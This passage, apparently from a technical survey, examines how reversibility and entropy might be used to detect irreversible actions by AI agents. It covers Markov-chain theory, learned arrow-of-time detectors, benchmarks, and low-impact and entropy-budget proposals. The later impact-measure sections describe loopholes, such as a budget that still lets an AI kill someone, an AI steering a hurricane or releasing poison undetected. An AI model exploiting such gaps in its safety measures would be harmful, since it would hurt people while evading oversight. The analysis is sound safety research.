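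A finite chain with positive stationary weight on every state is certain to return to any state it leaves, even without detailed balance. If it could leave a state for good, that state would lose probability and never regain it, so its stationary weight would be zero. Detailed balance adds only that the chain can retrace its steps. Without it, a token that always moves clockwise round the ring keeps returning to A but can't reverse any of its moves.

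The result means that if an agent's policy produces such a chain, the agent will return to any state it leaves by continuing to follow that policy. Every action the policy takes then has a degree of reversibility of 1. The result doesn't cover actions the policy never takes. For example, a robot that paces a balcony at random may satisfy detailed balance and still be able to drive off the edge.

The converse fails because the token on the driven ring can retrace every step and is certain to return, but detailed balance doesn't hold. Physical entropy production also doesn't determine whether an agent can return. The robot in the corridor can always go back, even though it heats its surroundings with every step. The box in the corner of the Sokoban puzzle can never be moved out, even if the push that put it there produced almost no heat.

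### Purposeful behaviour and directed cycles

A capable agent is likely to violate detailed balance, because useful activity tends to have an order. Vastola and Rajan give the example of a courting male fruit fly, which typically turns towards the female, taps her abdomen with his forelegs, extends a wing and then begins to sing. They propose using the entropy production rate to measure how far behaviour consists of such sequences, with detailed balance as the null hypothesis of no preferred order.

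They apply the measure to a Markov model that other researchers had fitted to video of mice moving in an open space. The model has 100 short units of movement and five broader states, including grooming, local investigation and social engagement. The rate was above zero in all five states and about twice as high during social engagement as in the others. A positive rate alone is weak evidence that the mice had a preferred order, since errors in the estimated transition probabilities would make the rate positive even if they had none. The difference between states is more interesting, but it could also partly reflect how much data there was for each.

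Looking at one variable at a time may also hide the order. Vastola and Rajan show that two chains which each satisfy detailed balance can form a larger chain that doesn't. Suppose an animal is either hungry or full, and either resting or foraging. It rests while hungry, goes foraging, becomes full, rests again and eventually gets hungry. A record of its hunger alone only alternates between two states, as does a record of its activity, and both look the same backwards. Together, the two records show a loop that runs in one direction. Irreversible parts can also combine into a reversible whole.

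Vastola and Rajan's method is unsuited to detecting permanent losses because they assume that the chain is irreducible, which excludes any behaviour that an animal will never stop or never resume. An injury that permanently ended some behaviour would fall outside the model. The same limitation would apply to artificial agents, which they suggest studying in the same way, in terms of high-level actions such as searching for food or fleeing from a predator.

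A directed cycle needn't be a cause for concern. Suppose a household robot takes a plate from the cupboard, lays the table, clears it after the meal, washes the plate, dries it and puts it away. A film of this played backwards would show the robot taking a clean plate from the cupboard and making it dirty in the sink, so the routine is far from detailed balance. Yet the robot returns the plate to the cupboard every day. A robot that moved the plate forwards or backwards through these stages at random would come much closer to detailed balance, but it would often leave dirty plates on the table.

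## Reading reversibility from the order of events: what learned detectors measure

An agent in an unfamiliar environment usually has recordings of what happened rather than a table of transition probabilities, and the easiest thing to learn from a recording is the order of events. If intact vases always come before broken ones, breaking a vase is probably hard to undo. Detectors built on this idea need no human labels, because the timestamps give the correct order. But events can follow a strict order and still lead back to the start, as with the robot that washes the plate and returns it to the cupboard every day. Depending on how it samples its recordings, a detector may respond to a lack of returns, to a failure of detailed balance, or merely to where the recordings began.

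### A potential that rises with time

In *Learning the Arrow of Time*, Rahaman, Wolf and colleagues (2019) look for a function h that gives every state a number and tends to rise as time passes. States that usually come late, such as a room full of broken vases, should get high numbers. The agent could then treat a jump in h as a sign that it has done something hard to undo.

For a small chain, h has an exact formula. Suppose the chain starts with probabilities p₀ and has transition matrix T under the agent's policy. After t steps its probabilities are p₀Tᵗ, so during the next step the average value of h rises by (p₀Tᵗ⁺¹ − p₀Tᵗ)·h, where the dot means multiplying state by state and adding up. Over N steps, everything cancels except the first and last terms, which leaves a total rise of (p₀Tᴺ − p₀)·h. Larger values of h would always give a larger rise, so Rahaman and colleagues subtract a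 penalty, λ/2 times the sum of the squares of h. If a state's probability changes by c between start and finish, its best value of h is the one that maximises ch − λh²/2, which is c/λ. For all states together,

h = (p₀Tᴺ − p₀)/λ.

The potential of a state is therefore the change in its probability over the recording, divided by λ.

If the chain starts in its stationary distribution, the distribution never changes, and h is zero everywhere. Rahaman and colleagues describe such a chain as starting "at equilibrium", but the formula requires only stationarity. It therefore gives zero for the driven ring of three positions, even though the ring steadily produces entropy, and for the second hand of a clock. A different penalty would not help, because the average of any function of the state stays constant in a stationary chain. On a ring, for example, no function can rise with every clockwise step,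 because it must return to its starting value after one lap.

If every recording of the ring starts with the token at A, h is no longer zero, but it reflects the starting point. The probability of A falls from 1 to about a third, and those of B and C each rise from 0 to about a third. Moving from A to B therefore raises h by 1/λ, moving from B to C leaves it unchanged, and moving from C to A lowers it by 1/λ. A token that was equally likely to go either way would produce the same h in the long run.

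The paper's two-state example raises a different problem. Whatever the present state, the next state is state 2 with probability α and state 1 with probability 1 − α. If both states are equally likely at the start, the formula gives h(2) − h(1) = (2α − 1)/λ, which is zero only at α = 1/2. Rahaman and colleagues call the chain perfectly reversible at that value, because it is as likely to step from 1 to 2 as from 2 to 1. But the chain satisfies detailed balance for any α strictly between 0 and 1, as every irreducible two-state chain does, and it is certain to return to either state. With α = 0.9, the flow is 0.09 in each direction, and returning from state 2 to state 1 takes ten steps on average.

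The formula depends only on the start and the finish, so it can also miss irreversible steps in between. For a chain that goes from state 1 to 2, 3 and 4 and stays there, h is proportional to (−1, 0, 0, 1), so it stays the same on the irreversible step from 2 to 3. Rahaman and colleagues fix this by also penalising the change in h at each step, which spaces the four values evenly.

### What the potential learned in practice

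For larger environments, a neural network learns h from recordings of an agent that acts at random. In one test, the agent wandered over a 7 × 7 grid in which about half the cells held a vase, and it destroyed any vase it walked into. The learned potential jumped by roughly the same amount each time a vase broke and otherwise stayed level. It therefore tracked the number of broken vases, whereas the relative reachability penalty hardly grows after the first few if the state records which vases are intact. Rahaman and colleagues then trained a second agent to reach a goal, with a penalty for large jumps in h. The penalty led it to break fewer vases but also to reach the goal less often. The researchers had not checked that every goal could be reached without breaking a vase, so unreachable goals may explain part of the drop.

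Adding random noise to the observations did little harm. Adding a clock did more, because the potential then rose steadily with the clock, and the jumps for broken vases were added to this rise. The steady rise was correct in a literal sense, since the agent can never return to an earlier state if the state includes the time. But a penalty based on every rise in h would apply even when the agent stood still.

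In another grid, the agent waters tomato plants that slowly dry out. The potential rose as the plants dried and fell when the agent watered them. Rahaman and colleagues show that these falls can serve as a reward for watering. Drying is reversible as long as the plant is alive, but the potential still rose because plants tend to dry under a random policy.

They also tested mountain car, a standard task in which a car with a weak engine has to get out of a valley. With friction added, h was highest for a car at rest at the bottom, and plotting −h for stationary cars roughly reproduced the shape of the terrain. Without friction, h was almost constant. Friction thus determined whether there was anything to learn, but it doesn't determine what the driver can undo. In their equations, the engine's full force is 60% of gravity's strongest pull along the track, so a car that has rolled down one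 of the gentler slopes can drive back up.

Rahaman and colleagues acknowledge that h is informative only in dissipative environments, which have friction or some other one-way loss. For a billiard ball on a frictionless table, the potential is flat because a ball with a random position and a random direction is already in a stationary distribution, like the token on the ring. Their own explanation, that every transition is as likely as its reverse, is slightly wrong, because reversing the motion also reverses the ball's velocity, so the reverse transition is between different states.

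The potential works better as a measure of how far a system has settled. Rahaman and colleagues simulated particles drifting towards the bottom of a bowl-shaped energy landscape and compared the average of −h with the free energy of the particles as a whole, which in theory can only fall. After rescaling, the two curves largely agreed.

A second caveat is that h depends on the policy that produced the recordings. If they show an expert in kintsugi, the Japanese art of repairing broken pottery, intact vases will tend to come after broken ones and h will fall when a vase breaks. Rahaman and colleagues call such policies "demonic", after the demon in James Clerk Maxwell's thought experiment that sorts molecules and so appears to defeat the second law. Averaging over all policies would make the experts a tiny minority, but nobody can compute that average for an interesting environment, so Rahaman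 and colleagues use one random policy instead. A random policy is unlikely to repair pottery by accident, but it is also unlikely to explore much, and it can't show what a skilled agent could undo.

*Time Reversal as Self-Supervision* (2018) uses similar recordings to teach a robot recovery. Many tasks are easier to undo than to do, so the robot starts from a finished state, such as a bottle with its cap screwed on, and disturbs it at random. Playing the recording backwards gives the robot examples of how to reach the finished state. A potential trained on the original recordings would rise as the robot unscrewed the cap, even though the robot was collecting the data it needed to learn to screw the cap back on.

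### Guessing which state came first

Grinsztajn and colleagues also learn from the order of events, but without a potential. A cartoon near the start of their paper shows two robots considering whether a change from A to B is reversible. The first robot reasons from physics and answers yes, because going from B to A wouldn't contradict any physical law. The second, which represents the paper's method, finds the question easy because "B → A is as likely as A → B".

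Their formal definition calls an action reversible if some policy is certain to bring the agent back, and neither answer matches it. The first robot describes time-reversal symmetry, so even a shattered glass would pass its test. The second compares the frequencies of two transitions, as detailed balance does. The van that has to drive round the block fails this second test because it never goes straight from B to A.

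Their method uses a precedence estimator, ψ(s, s′). If a recording contains both s and s′, and we pick at random one moment when the agent was in each, ψ(s, s′) is the probability that the moment in s′ came later. A neural network learns this probability by putting shuffled pairs of observations into chronological order. Ferret (2021), in *Self-Supervised Reversibility-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, a post on the same work, compares dropping a glass with dropping a rubber ball. The glass is always on the table before it is in pieces on the floor, so the estimator gives 1. The ball bounces back up, so each order is equally common and the estimator gives 1/2.

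To score an action a in state s, Grinsztajn and colleagues average ψ(s′, s) over the states s′ that the action may lead to. The result, which they call empirical reversibility and write φ̄, is the probability that the old state comes after the new one. Their main theorem is

φ̄_π(s, a) ≥ φ_π(s, a)/2,

where φ_π is the true probability of returning to s under the policy π that produced the recordings. The factor of one half allows for the bouncing ball. The ball always returns, so φ_π is 1, but it is found at the top after the bottom only half the time.

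By this theorem, a score near zero means that the agent rarely returns under that policy, but a high score doesn't guarantee that it is likely to return. Suppose a climber on a ledge tries to reach the platform above, with a 1% chance of success and a 99% chance of a fatal fall. A climber who reaches the platform always steps back down to the ledge and tries again. Every complete recording that includes the platform therefore starts on the ledge and returns there before the fall, so the ledge appears before the platform as often as after it. Stepping down from the platform scores 1/2, the same as the rubber ball, although the climber has only a 1% chance of getting back up. This is the more dangerous kind of error for a safety check because it lets an irreversible action through.

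The theorem also concerns a single policy, while the agent's ability to return depends on the best available one. Grinsztajn and colleagues connect the two by proving that if the policy takes every action with probability at least ρ, then φ̄ is at least ρᴷ/2 times the best chance of returning within K steps. This bound weakens exponentially as K grows. In one of their examples from Sokoban, the box-pushing puzzle, undoing a push against a wall takes at least 17 further moves. If the agent chose uniformly at random among four moves, a score would have to be below about 3 × 10⁻¹¹ for the bound to rule out such a return.

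### What the time window does

In practice, Grinsztajn and colleagues compare only pairs of observations at most w steps apart. Ferret explains that distant events tend to be either trivial or impossible to order. The choice of w also changes what the detector measures.

With no window and very long recordings, any two states of a finite irreducible chain score 1/2. The chain keeps visiting both, and the visits spread evenly over the recording, so a random visit to one is as likely to come before a random visit to the other as after it. If the chain leaves a state for good, all visits to that state come early, and the states where the chain settles score close to 1 as successors of that state. In this setting, the detector tests whether the chain returns under the policy that produced the recordings. It would still wrongly label parking as irreversible for the robot that stays at its charging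 point but could leave at any time.

With a window of one step, the detector sees only consecutive states. In a settled chain, it sees s followed by s′ with probability J(s, s′) = π(s)P(s, s′), the flow from s to s′. It sees the opposite order with probability J(s′, s). A perfect estimator therefore gives

ψ(s, s′) = J(s, s′) / [J(s, s′) + J(s′, s)],

and the logarithm of its odds is

ln[ψ(s, s′)/ψ(s′, s)] = ln[J(s, s′)/J(s′, s)].

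This is zero for every pair of connected states exactly when detailed balance holds. Its average over the steps the chain takes is the entropy production rate σ. So the same network, trained on the same settled environment, would learn about returns when the window is long and about entropy production when the window is one step.

The table gives the two scores for a step in the direction named. A score of 1/2 suggests that the step is reversible, and a score of 1 suggests that it is irreversible.

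| Chain and step | Does the chain return? | No window, very long recordings | Window 1, settled chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draughty door, closed to open | Yes | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Driven ring, one step clockwise | Yes | 1/2 | 0.9 |
| Second hand of a clock, one step | Yes | 1/2 | 1 |
| Vase with one-in-a-million repairs, intact to broken | Yes, after a million minutes on average | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Vase with no repairs, intact to broken | No | 1 | No such steps to observe |

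For the vase with rare repairs, both scores are misleading if the owner wants it back this week. Day-long recordings that begin with an intact vase would almost always show the breakage and never the repair, which would push the score towards 1. That score would be a better warning, but it would result from the length and starting point of the recordings.

Windows of intermediate length can produce false alarms. Suppose a token moves around a ring of ten positions, always one step clockwise. After moving from position 4 to position 5, it needs nine more steps to get back to 4. Within a window of three, 4 can appear before 5 but never after it, so ψ is 1. The same is true of every other step, so the detector classifies them all as irreversible, although the token is certain to return after each one. Here φ_π is 1 and the windowed φ̄ is 0, so the theorem does not carry over to the windowed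 estimator. Widening the window to nine includes the returns and lowers ψ to 1/2.

The Sokoban push that takes 17 moves to undo raises the same difficulty. With a window shorter than 17 moves, the detector could never be shown the original position after the push. Even with a longer window, a random agent would seldom find those 17 moves. The network may still classify the push correctly by generalising from similar positions, and Grinsztajn and colleagues report that its estimates closely matched the truth in Sokoban. But that success depends on the network and the variety of levels, because the recordings of this pair of states would suggest that the push can't be undone.

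They also acknowledge that if an agent always happens to visit one state before another, the classifier may learn that order as if the environment required it. They therefore assume that the agent's policy keeps changing as it learns and stays somewhat random.

### Where the detector worked

In 2021, Grinsztajn and colleagues used the detector in two ways. One version subtracts a penalty from the reward when a transition looks irreversible. The other rejects any action that looks too hard to undo and resamples from the policy until it gets an acceptable one.

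They tested the penalty and the veto in Turf, a small grid where grass turns brown when the agent steps on it. An ordinary agent took shortcuts across the grass, while an agent with the penalty learned to keep to the stone path. An agent with the veto, using a detector trained beforehand on recordings of random behavior, learned to reach the goal without spoiling any grass during training, although it learned more slowly. Brown grass never recovers in Turf, so under any policy the order of events correctly indicates that the agent cannot undo the damage.

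In Cartpole+, the agent has to balance a pole on a cart for up to 50,000 steps. With the detector's threshold set to 0.4, an agent that chose actions at random and redrew any the detector rejected balanced the pole for all 50,000 steps. Two standard learning algorithms reached at most 1,152 and 2,801 steps. The detector had learned only from random attempts lasting about 20 steps. These attempts suited the method well because each began with the pole nearly upright and ended with it falling, so greater tilts, which are harder to correct, tended to come later.

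The penalty also helped in Sokoban, where an agent trained with it learned faster and consistently solved a set of 1,000 levels. According to Ferret, only about 1% of actions in the game are irreversible, but roughly half of all levels require at least one, for example when a target is next to a wall. A strict veto on irreversible actions would have made those levels impossible, whereas the agent had evidently learned to accept the penalty when necessary.

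### Asking a person, counting returns and rolling back

A year later, *When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) took the more direct approach of asking a person whether the agent could still get from a given state back to where it started. If the agent can get from s to s′ and from s′ back to the start, it can get from s to the start. An agent that can no longer return therefore can't regain that ability without help, so each recording divides into a recoverable part followed by an unrecoverable part. The paper's system, PAINT, finds the boundary by asking about the midpoint, then about the midpoint of whichever half contains the boundary, and so on. A recording of 1,000 states takes about ten questions.

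PAINT trains a classifier on the labels and uses it to penalise unrecoverable states and to request a reset when the agent seems to be stuck. In a maze with trenches that the agent could fall into but not leave, PAINT needed about 3,260 labels for 200,000 states. It needed about 80 resets to learn to place a mug on a table and 124 to insert a peg, or roughly one for every 25,000 steps. The precedence method, with a similar rule for requesting resets, needed significantly more. Xie and colleagues describe that method as predicting whether a transition is more likely than its reverse, which is close to the cartoon robot's version.

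PAINT's classifier didn't learn reversibility perfectly either. In the maze, it correctly marked the route to the goal as recoverable but marked everywhere else as stuck, including places the agent could have left. Xie and colleagues point out that these errors helped the agent by keeping it on the route. The same labels would be a poor guide for an agent with a different goal.

In *Learning to Undo*, Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal (2025) replace the classifier with a running average. After each action, their program records whether the agent returns to the earlier state within K steps. The average estimates the probability of such a return under the agent's current policy. They criticise the precedence estimator's fixed window for missing longer routes back, but their K sets a similar limit.

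They combined this estimate with a rollback, which returns the agent to its previous state whenever a move turns out much worse than expected. Their tests included a grid walk beside a cliff and a taxi task in which the agent must pick up and deliver a passenger, with a penalty of 10 for an illegal pick-up or drop-off.

| Method | Cliff: average reward | Cliff: falls per episode | Taxi: average reward | Taxi: illegal moves per episode |
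|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | −399.8 | 2.2 | −1,652.9 | 110.2 |
| Reversibility penalty only | −427.5 | 2.4 | −1,686.1 | 111.8 |
| Rollback only | −174.9 | 0.004 | −551.8 | 0.03 |
| Full method | −179.8 | 0.004 | −567.1 | 0.07 |

The reversibility penalty made the results slightly worse, with or without rollback. Sorstkins and colleagues attribute this to frequent resets and to moves that leave the agent where it was. In both tasks, a harmful action can be reversible. An agent that falls off the cliff loses 100 points and returns to the starting square. If it stepped off from that square, it ends up where it was, so the action is perfectly reversible by the definition of φ. An illegal pick-up also leaves the taxi and passenger where they were, so a penalty for irreversibility gives the agent no reason to avoid either mistake.

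The benefit of rollback is also smaller than it looks. In the taxi task, the full method undid 111.5 moves per episode, about as many as the illegal moves ordinary Q-learning made, so the agent apparently kept trying them. If undone moves carry no penalty, the average rewards almost exactly match the reported numbers of steps, deliveries and remaining mistakes, so the improvement seems to come from cancelling the penalties. Sorstkins and colleagues acknowledge that rollback needs a way to restore the previous state, which may be hard to provide outside a simulator. Where the previous state can be restored, every action is reversible, so a detector has little left to identify.

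Shaik and Venkataraman (2026) make the latest criticism of temporal-order detectors in *REVERSAL-BENCH*, a set of simulated robot tasks with an adjustable degree of irreversibility. They consider an object that has fallen out of the robot's reach and lies still. Successive observations are identical, so they look the same in either order, as they would if the object were resting safely on the table. A classifier that compares successive states can't tell the two situations apart. The vase that nobody repairs passes the detailed-balance test for the same reason. The criticism is decisive against a detector that must recognise when the robot is stuck, but weaker against one that screens actions beforehand, because the fall itself still has a clear direction in time.

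Their alternative is a "reset oracle", which saves the simulator's state, searches for a way back to the start and then restores the saved state. This directly tests the agent's ability to return. But the search can miss a route that exists, so the oracle may label some recoverable states as irreversible.

Shaik and Venkataraman also tested the rollback method, along with several others meant for robots that learn without resets. As the irreversible region grew, the robots got trapped more often. No robot ended up trapped in a twin environment that had the same layout but an escapable trap. A safety filter trained on the oracle's labels reduced the rate of trapping from 63% to zero when the region was small, but only from 93% to 91% when it was largest.

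Accurate detection may not be enough. In a task where a robot arm pushes a cube near the edge of a table, a learned detector predicted falls almost perfectly. The cube still fell in about 95% of runs at the highest setting tested, with or without the filter, because it was already sliding outwards and the arm couldn't reach round to block it. A filter guided by the oracle did no better.

### Learning the thermodynamic arrow

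Physicists have also trained classifiers to detect the direction of time, in systems where theory gives the highest accuracy any classifier could achieve. *Machine learning the thermodynamic arrow of time* (Seif, Hafezi and Jarzynski, 2019) sets up a guessing game. Half the recordings show an experimenter changing some feature of a small system, such as the position of a trap that holds a particle, from A to B. The other half show the change from B to A played backwards, so the trap again appears to move from A to B. The player has to say which kind each recording is.

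Crooks's theorem gives the best possible answer. With even odds to begin with, the probability that the recording runs forwards is

P(forward) = 1/(1 + exp(−ω)), where ω = (W − ΔF)/kT.

W is the work done on the system, ΔF is the change in free energy and ω is the entropy produced. The log-odds that the recording runs forward equal ω. The best strategy is therefore to guess "forward" whenever W is greater than ΔF, and no other detail of the recording improves the guess.

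Seif and colleagues trained neural networks on simulated recordings without giving them this formula. Besides the particle, they simulated a chain of ten spins, which are tiny magnets that point up or down. They varied either the magnetic field around the spins or the coupling between neighbours. Heat flips the spins at random, which makes it harder to tell whether a recording is running forward or backward.

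| System | Best possible accuracy | Accuracy achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Particle in a moving trap | 84% | 84% |
| Spins in a changing field, at three rising temperatures | 81%, 63%, 58% | 80%, 61%, 57% |
| Spins with changing coupling, convolutional network | 89%, 60%, 56% | 89%, 59%, 54% |
| Spins with changing coupling, logistic regression | 89%, 60%, 56% | 67%, 50%, 50% |

The networks came close to the limit, and their confidence closely followed the formula. For the changing field, a simplified version relied mostly on how many spins pointed each way. For the changing coupling, it relied on whether neighbouring spins agreed. These quantities determine the work in each case. But when the process was far from reversible, a network could score well without using the work, because other differences between the recordings were enough to tell them apart. These easy cases are therefore a weak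 test of whether a detector has learned the intended quantity.

Even a perfect classifier in this game measures only entropy production. The best possible accuracy falls towards 50% if the experimenter moves the trap very slowly and approaches 100% if the trap moves quickly. In both cases, the experimenter can move the trap back and wait for the particle to settle around its old position.

Meng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning the arrow of time in solid-state spins*, ran a similar test on a real quantum system of ten qubits in a diamond, one belonging to an electron and nine to carbon nuclei. In the forward process, the electron started colder than the nuclei, and four rounds of interaction let heat flow between them. The researchers measured every qubit after each round. The reverse process started from the final state of the forward one and applied the opposite interactions.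 A neural network told forward and reverse recordings apart with about 92% accuracy, and a clustering algorithm given no labels reached about 91%.

As a control, Meng and colleagues trained the same network on simulated runs without the intermediate measurements. Its accuracy fell to about 50%, because quantum evolution without measurement can retrace its path exactly, leaving no difference to detect. With the measurements, heat flowed and entropy rose in the forward runs, while the reverse runs started near maximum entropy and stayed almost level. As with the potential h, much of the difference came from the starting conditions. The arrow of time also didn't limit what the experimenters could restore, since they prepared the qubits afresh for every run.

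Classifiers can also measure asymmetry where no formula is available. *Nonequilibrium physics of brain dynamics* (2025) describes a method called TENET, which trains a classifier to tell recordings of brain signals from the same recordings run backwards. The more accurate the classifier, the more the signals differ from their reversals. A poor score may only reflect the classifier's limits. On the coldest spin chain with changing coupling, logistic regression reached 67% accuracy where 89% was possible, because the work depended on pairs of neighbouring spins and logistic regression could only add up single spins. On the two warmer chains it did no better than chance, although the recordings did have a direction.

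## Entropy as a measure of what an AI has done

Designers could try to measure an AI's effects by physical entropy, instead of learning from recordings which changes are hard to undo. Entropy is defined without reference to human values, and it applies to both vases and computers. But existing proposals differ on whether dissipation should count against an AI or in its favour.

### A budget for entropy production

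Eliezer Yudkowsky's "strawberry problem" asks how to get a very capable AI to make two strawberries that are identical at the cellular level without doing anything disruptive. Because nobody can list every disruptive action to forbid, one suggested answer is an entropy budget. The AI predicts how much entropy the surrounding region will produce per second if the AI carries out a plan and if it does nothing. It may go ahead only if the two rates differ by less than some amount δ. This would rule out anything on a huge physical scale, such as covering a continent with strawberry laboratories. The suggestion rests on a conjecture that useful work needs far less entropy production than an existential disaster does.

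To compare a plan with doing nothing, the AI has to estimate an average total, not predict individual storms. Weather is chaotic, so any action changes it unpredictably, but the average total is much less sensitive to small disturbances.

Entropy production measures physical scale rather than harm, which is a more serious weakness. A resting person gives off heat at about 100 watts and an electric kettle at about 2,000. Switching on the kettle therefore changes the local rate of entropy production about twenty times as much as the person's death would, so a budget that allows ordinary housework would also allow the AI to kill someone. The conjecture is more plausible for catastrophes. Killing most of humanity would stop most industry, and a limit on decreases as well as increases in entropy production would apply to that drop. But the limit would have to cover the whole planet for a long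 time and would depend on the AI's own predictions being right.

### Differences "lost in entropy"

In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2015) treat dissipation as a sign that an action was harmless. Their AI maximises u − μR, where u is its ordinary goal, R is a penalty for impact and μ sets the penalty's weight. To define impact, they imagine sending the signal that switches on the AI through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. The AI has low impact if the future looks much the same whether or not the signal gets through.

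The two futures can't match exactly, since even a small action moves some particles. One version of the penalty therefore compares them only on a vast number of varied quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. The AI's own electricity use can't be on the list, but a whole county's use could be if the AI's share is too small to distinguish from normal variation, although an entropy budget would still count that share.

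Another version measures impact by whether anyone could later tell that the AI had run. Armstrong and Levinstein give the example of a person who lived in nineteenth-century London and left no record. If nobody today can tell whether this person existed, the person very probably had little impact. For the AI, they imagine an ideal reasoner who receives data from a slice of the future, perhaps fifty years on, a little at a time. The more data the reasoner needs before the evidence favours one answer about whether the AI ran by about 10 to 1, the lower the impact. The penalty R should therefore fall as the fraction of the data needed rises, but their printed formula sets R equal to that fraction, which would penalise the AI for being hard to detect. They say that a difference "lost in entropy or absorbed into a chaotic and unpredictable process" certainly counts as low impact.

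Destruction generally still counts under this measure. If an AI burns down a library, the smoke soon disperses, but the library is still standing in the world without the AI, so the two worlds remain easy to tell apart. However, the measure doesn't count harms that leave no trace by the time of the comparison. If someone had secretly killed the forgotten Londoner, the killing might be as hard to detect today as the fact that the Londoner ever lived.

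Arbital's *Low impact*, an article on a reference site about AI alignment, raises a related objection. If every action rearranges the air anyway, an AI may treat steering a hurricane as having no extra impact. Armstrong and Levinstein reduce this danger by concentrating on effects that the AI can predict. In one of their examples, an AI gives a capricious voter apricots instead of biscuits for breakfast, and the voter then swings a very close election. They consider this low impact because many other minor events could have swung the election. But Arbital asks whether, on this approach, an AI could release a poison as long as it didn't know who would get hurt. A measure that followed only named individuals might miss the poisoning, but one that included the total number of deaths would catch it. Thermodynamics doesn't determine what a measure should include, because that depends on what people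 care about.

A designer could impose both an entropy budget, which limits how much a plan dissipates, and an undetectability requirement, which limits what remains different afterwards. Each would cover some gaps in the other. For example, Arbital warns that an AI told to leave the world undisturbed might build a weather-control system to stop its later actions from affecting the weather. Such a system would probably use enough energy to exceed an entropy budget. But a plan could satisfy both requirements and still do something that nobody can undo.

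### The heat cost of losing a gigabyte

Rolf Landauer's principle gives the minimum heat released by erasing information. Erasing a bit means resetting it to 0, whatever it held before. If the bit was equally likely to be 0 or 1, this releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature of the surroundings. At 300 kelvins, that is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693, or about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A review, *Second law, entropy production, and reversibility in thermodynamics of information* (2017), cites experiments that verified the principle.

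At Landauer's limit, wiping a gigabyte, or eight billion bits, need release only about 2.3 × 10⁻¹¹ joules of heat. Heating a litre of water from 20 to 100 degrees Celsius takes about 335,000 joules, enough to wipe about 15 million billion gigabytes at that limit. Any cap on the entropy an AI may produce that let it heat water for tea would therefore also let it erase a gigabyte holding the only recordings of an extinct language.

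Real computers use far more energy than the minimum. Van Rooyen (2026), in *First-Order Recoverability Collapse in Self-Referential Information Decoders*, estimates that current AI chips use around 10⁻¹² joules per operation, more than eight orders of magnitude above Landauer's limit. If wiping each bit took that much energy, wiping the gigabyte would take 0.008 joules, still about 40 million times less than the water.

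Landauer's limit depends on whether there is another copy of the data, not on what the data are worth. *Thermodynamic and Logical Reversibilities Revisited* (Sagawa, 2013) describes an operation on two memory cells that hold the same bit. A circuit can reset the second cell to 0 by flipping it whenever the first holds 1. The first cell still has the bit, so no information is lost and there is no minimum amount of heat that the reset must release. In principle, then, we could tell from the heat released whether a computer had deleted a duplicate or the last copy, but the difference of 2.3 × 10⁻¹¹ joules would be undetectable in a computer that used 0.008 joules either way.

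| Event | Least heat involved | Does a difference remain after fifty years? | Can the AI undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heating a litre of water and letting it cool | 335,000 J | No | No need, since the water cools by itself |
| Deleting a gigabyte that has a backup | None | No | Yes, by copying the backup |
| Deleting the only copy, which people would have kept | 2.3 × 10⁻¹¹ J | Yes | No |
| Deleting the only copy a week before its owner would have | 2.3 × 10⁻¹¹ J | No | No |

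An entropy budget would penalize heating the water most, while a test of lasting differences would penalize only the loss of the copy that people would have kept, which seems better. But this test also fails to measure whether the AI can undo its action, as the last row shows.

A related suggestion is to measure the heat from the AI's own computer. If erasing a bit always releases some minimum heat, the measurement limits how many bits the computer can have erased, and perhaps how long it can have searched for a plan. At 300 kelvins, a 1,000-watt computer could erase at most about 3.5 × 10²³ bits per second. But if each operation uses 10⁻¹² joules, the computer performs only about 10¹⁵ operations per second, so the limit is several hundred million times too loose. Heat also doesn't strictly limit search, because a computation that erases nothing has no minimum heat output.

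### Logical and thermodynamic reversibility

A computation is logically reversible if it is invertible in the sense of Uffink's list. In Sagawa's examples, NOT is reversible because it swaps 0 and 1, while ERASE is irreversible because it turns both into 0.

Sagawa shows that erasing a bit can be thermodynamically reversible without violating Landauer's principle. The example is a box that contains a single gas particle and has a wall down the middle. The box stores 0 if the particle is on the left and 1 if it is on the right, and both are equally likely at first. To erase the bit, an experimenter removes the wall and slowly pushes a piston in from the right until the particle can only be in the left half.

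The compression takes kT ln 2 of work, all of which passes into the surroundings as heat. The surroundings gain k ln 2 of entropy, and the memory loses the same amount because it had two equally likely states and now has one. Total entropy doesn't change, so the erasure is thermodynamically reversible, although it is logically irreversible. Landauer's minimum is therefore an amount of heat, not an amount of entropy production. In this ideal case, destroying the data would use none of an entropy budget.

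The experimenter can also run the process backwards. The particle pushes the piston out again, which returns the kT ln 2 of work, and the experimenter puts the wall back. The particle is again equally likely to be on either side, but it may not be on the side where it started. Sagawa stresses that thermodynamic reversibility concerns the probability distribution, not the individual case. Someone who reversed the erasure of a gigabyte in this way would get back the work and a gigabyte of random bits. The chance that these bits match the original data is one in 2 to the power of eight billion.

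Actions that produce entropy can often be undone. For example, a real computer produces entropy whenever it performs a NOT operation at a useful speed, but a second NOT restores the bit exactly.

Erasing a more realistic memory without producing entropy would be very slow. Such a memory has an energy barrier between its two states, which prevents heat from flipping the bit. The experimenter has to lower this barrier slowly enough for the particle to stay in equilibrium. The time this takes grows exponentially with the barrier's height, so more reliable memories take longer to erase reversibly.

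Logical reversibility, unlike thermodynamic reversibility, depends on what counts as part of the memory. Sagawa notes that erased information may survive, in principle, in the microscopic motion of the surroundings. If the logical state included every detail of the universe, erasure could be logically reversible. But no real computer can recover the information from that motion, so in practice it is lost. Someone modelling an agent must likewise decide what to include in its state, but the agent also needs the means to act on any record that survives.

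### Recent theories that appeal to entropy

*Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (Fagan, 2026) defines intelligence in terms of dissipation. An agent's causal footprint is all the dissipation it causes in its surroundings, beyond what would have occurred if it had been a passive object. Fagan measures intelligence by dividing this footprint by the amount of information the agent irreversibly processes. For a given amount of such processing, an agent that causes more dissipation therefore scores higher. Someone who burns down a forest with one match has an enormous footprint, although Fagan also allows for a version that counts only the part that serves a goal.

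For safety, Fagan limits how fast the footprint can grow and how fast the system can irreversibly process information. After a disturbance, the system must also return to its earlier internal encoding with probability close to 1 and at a bounded cost. This requirement resembles the agent's ability to return, but it concerns the AI's own structure, so a robot that always recovers its balance could still break the vases around it.

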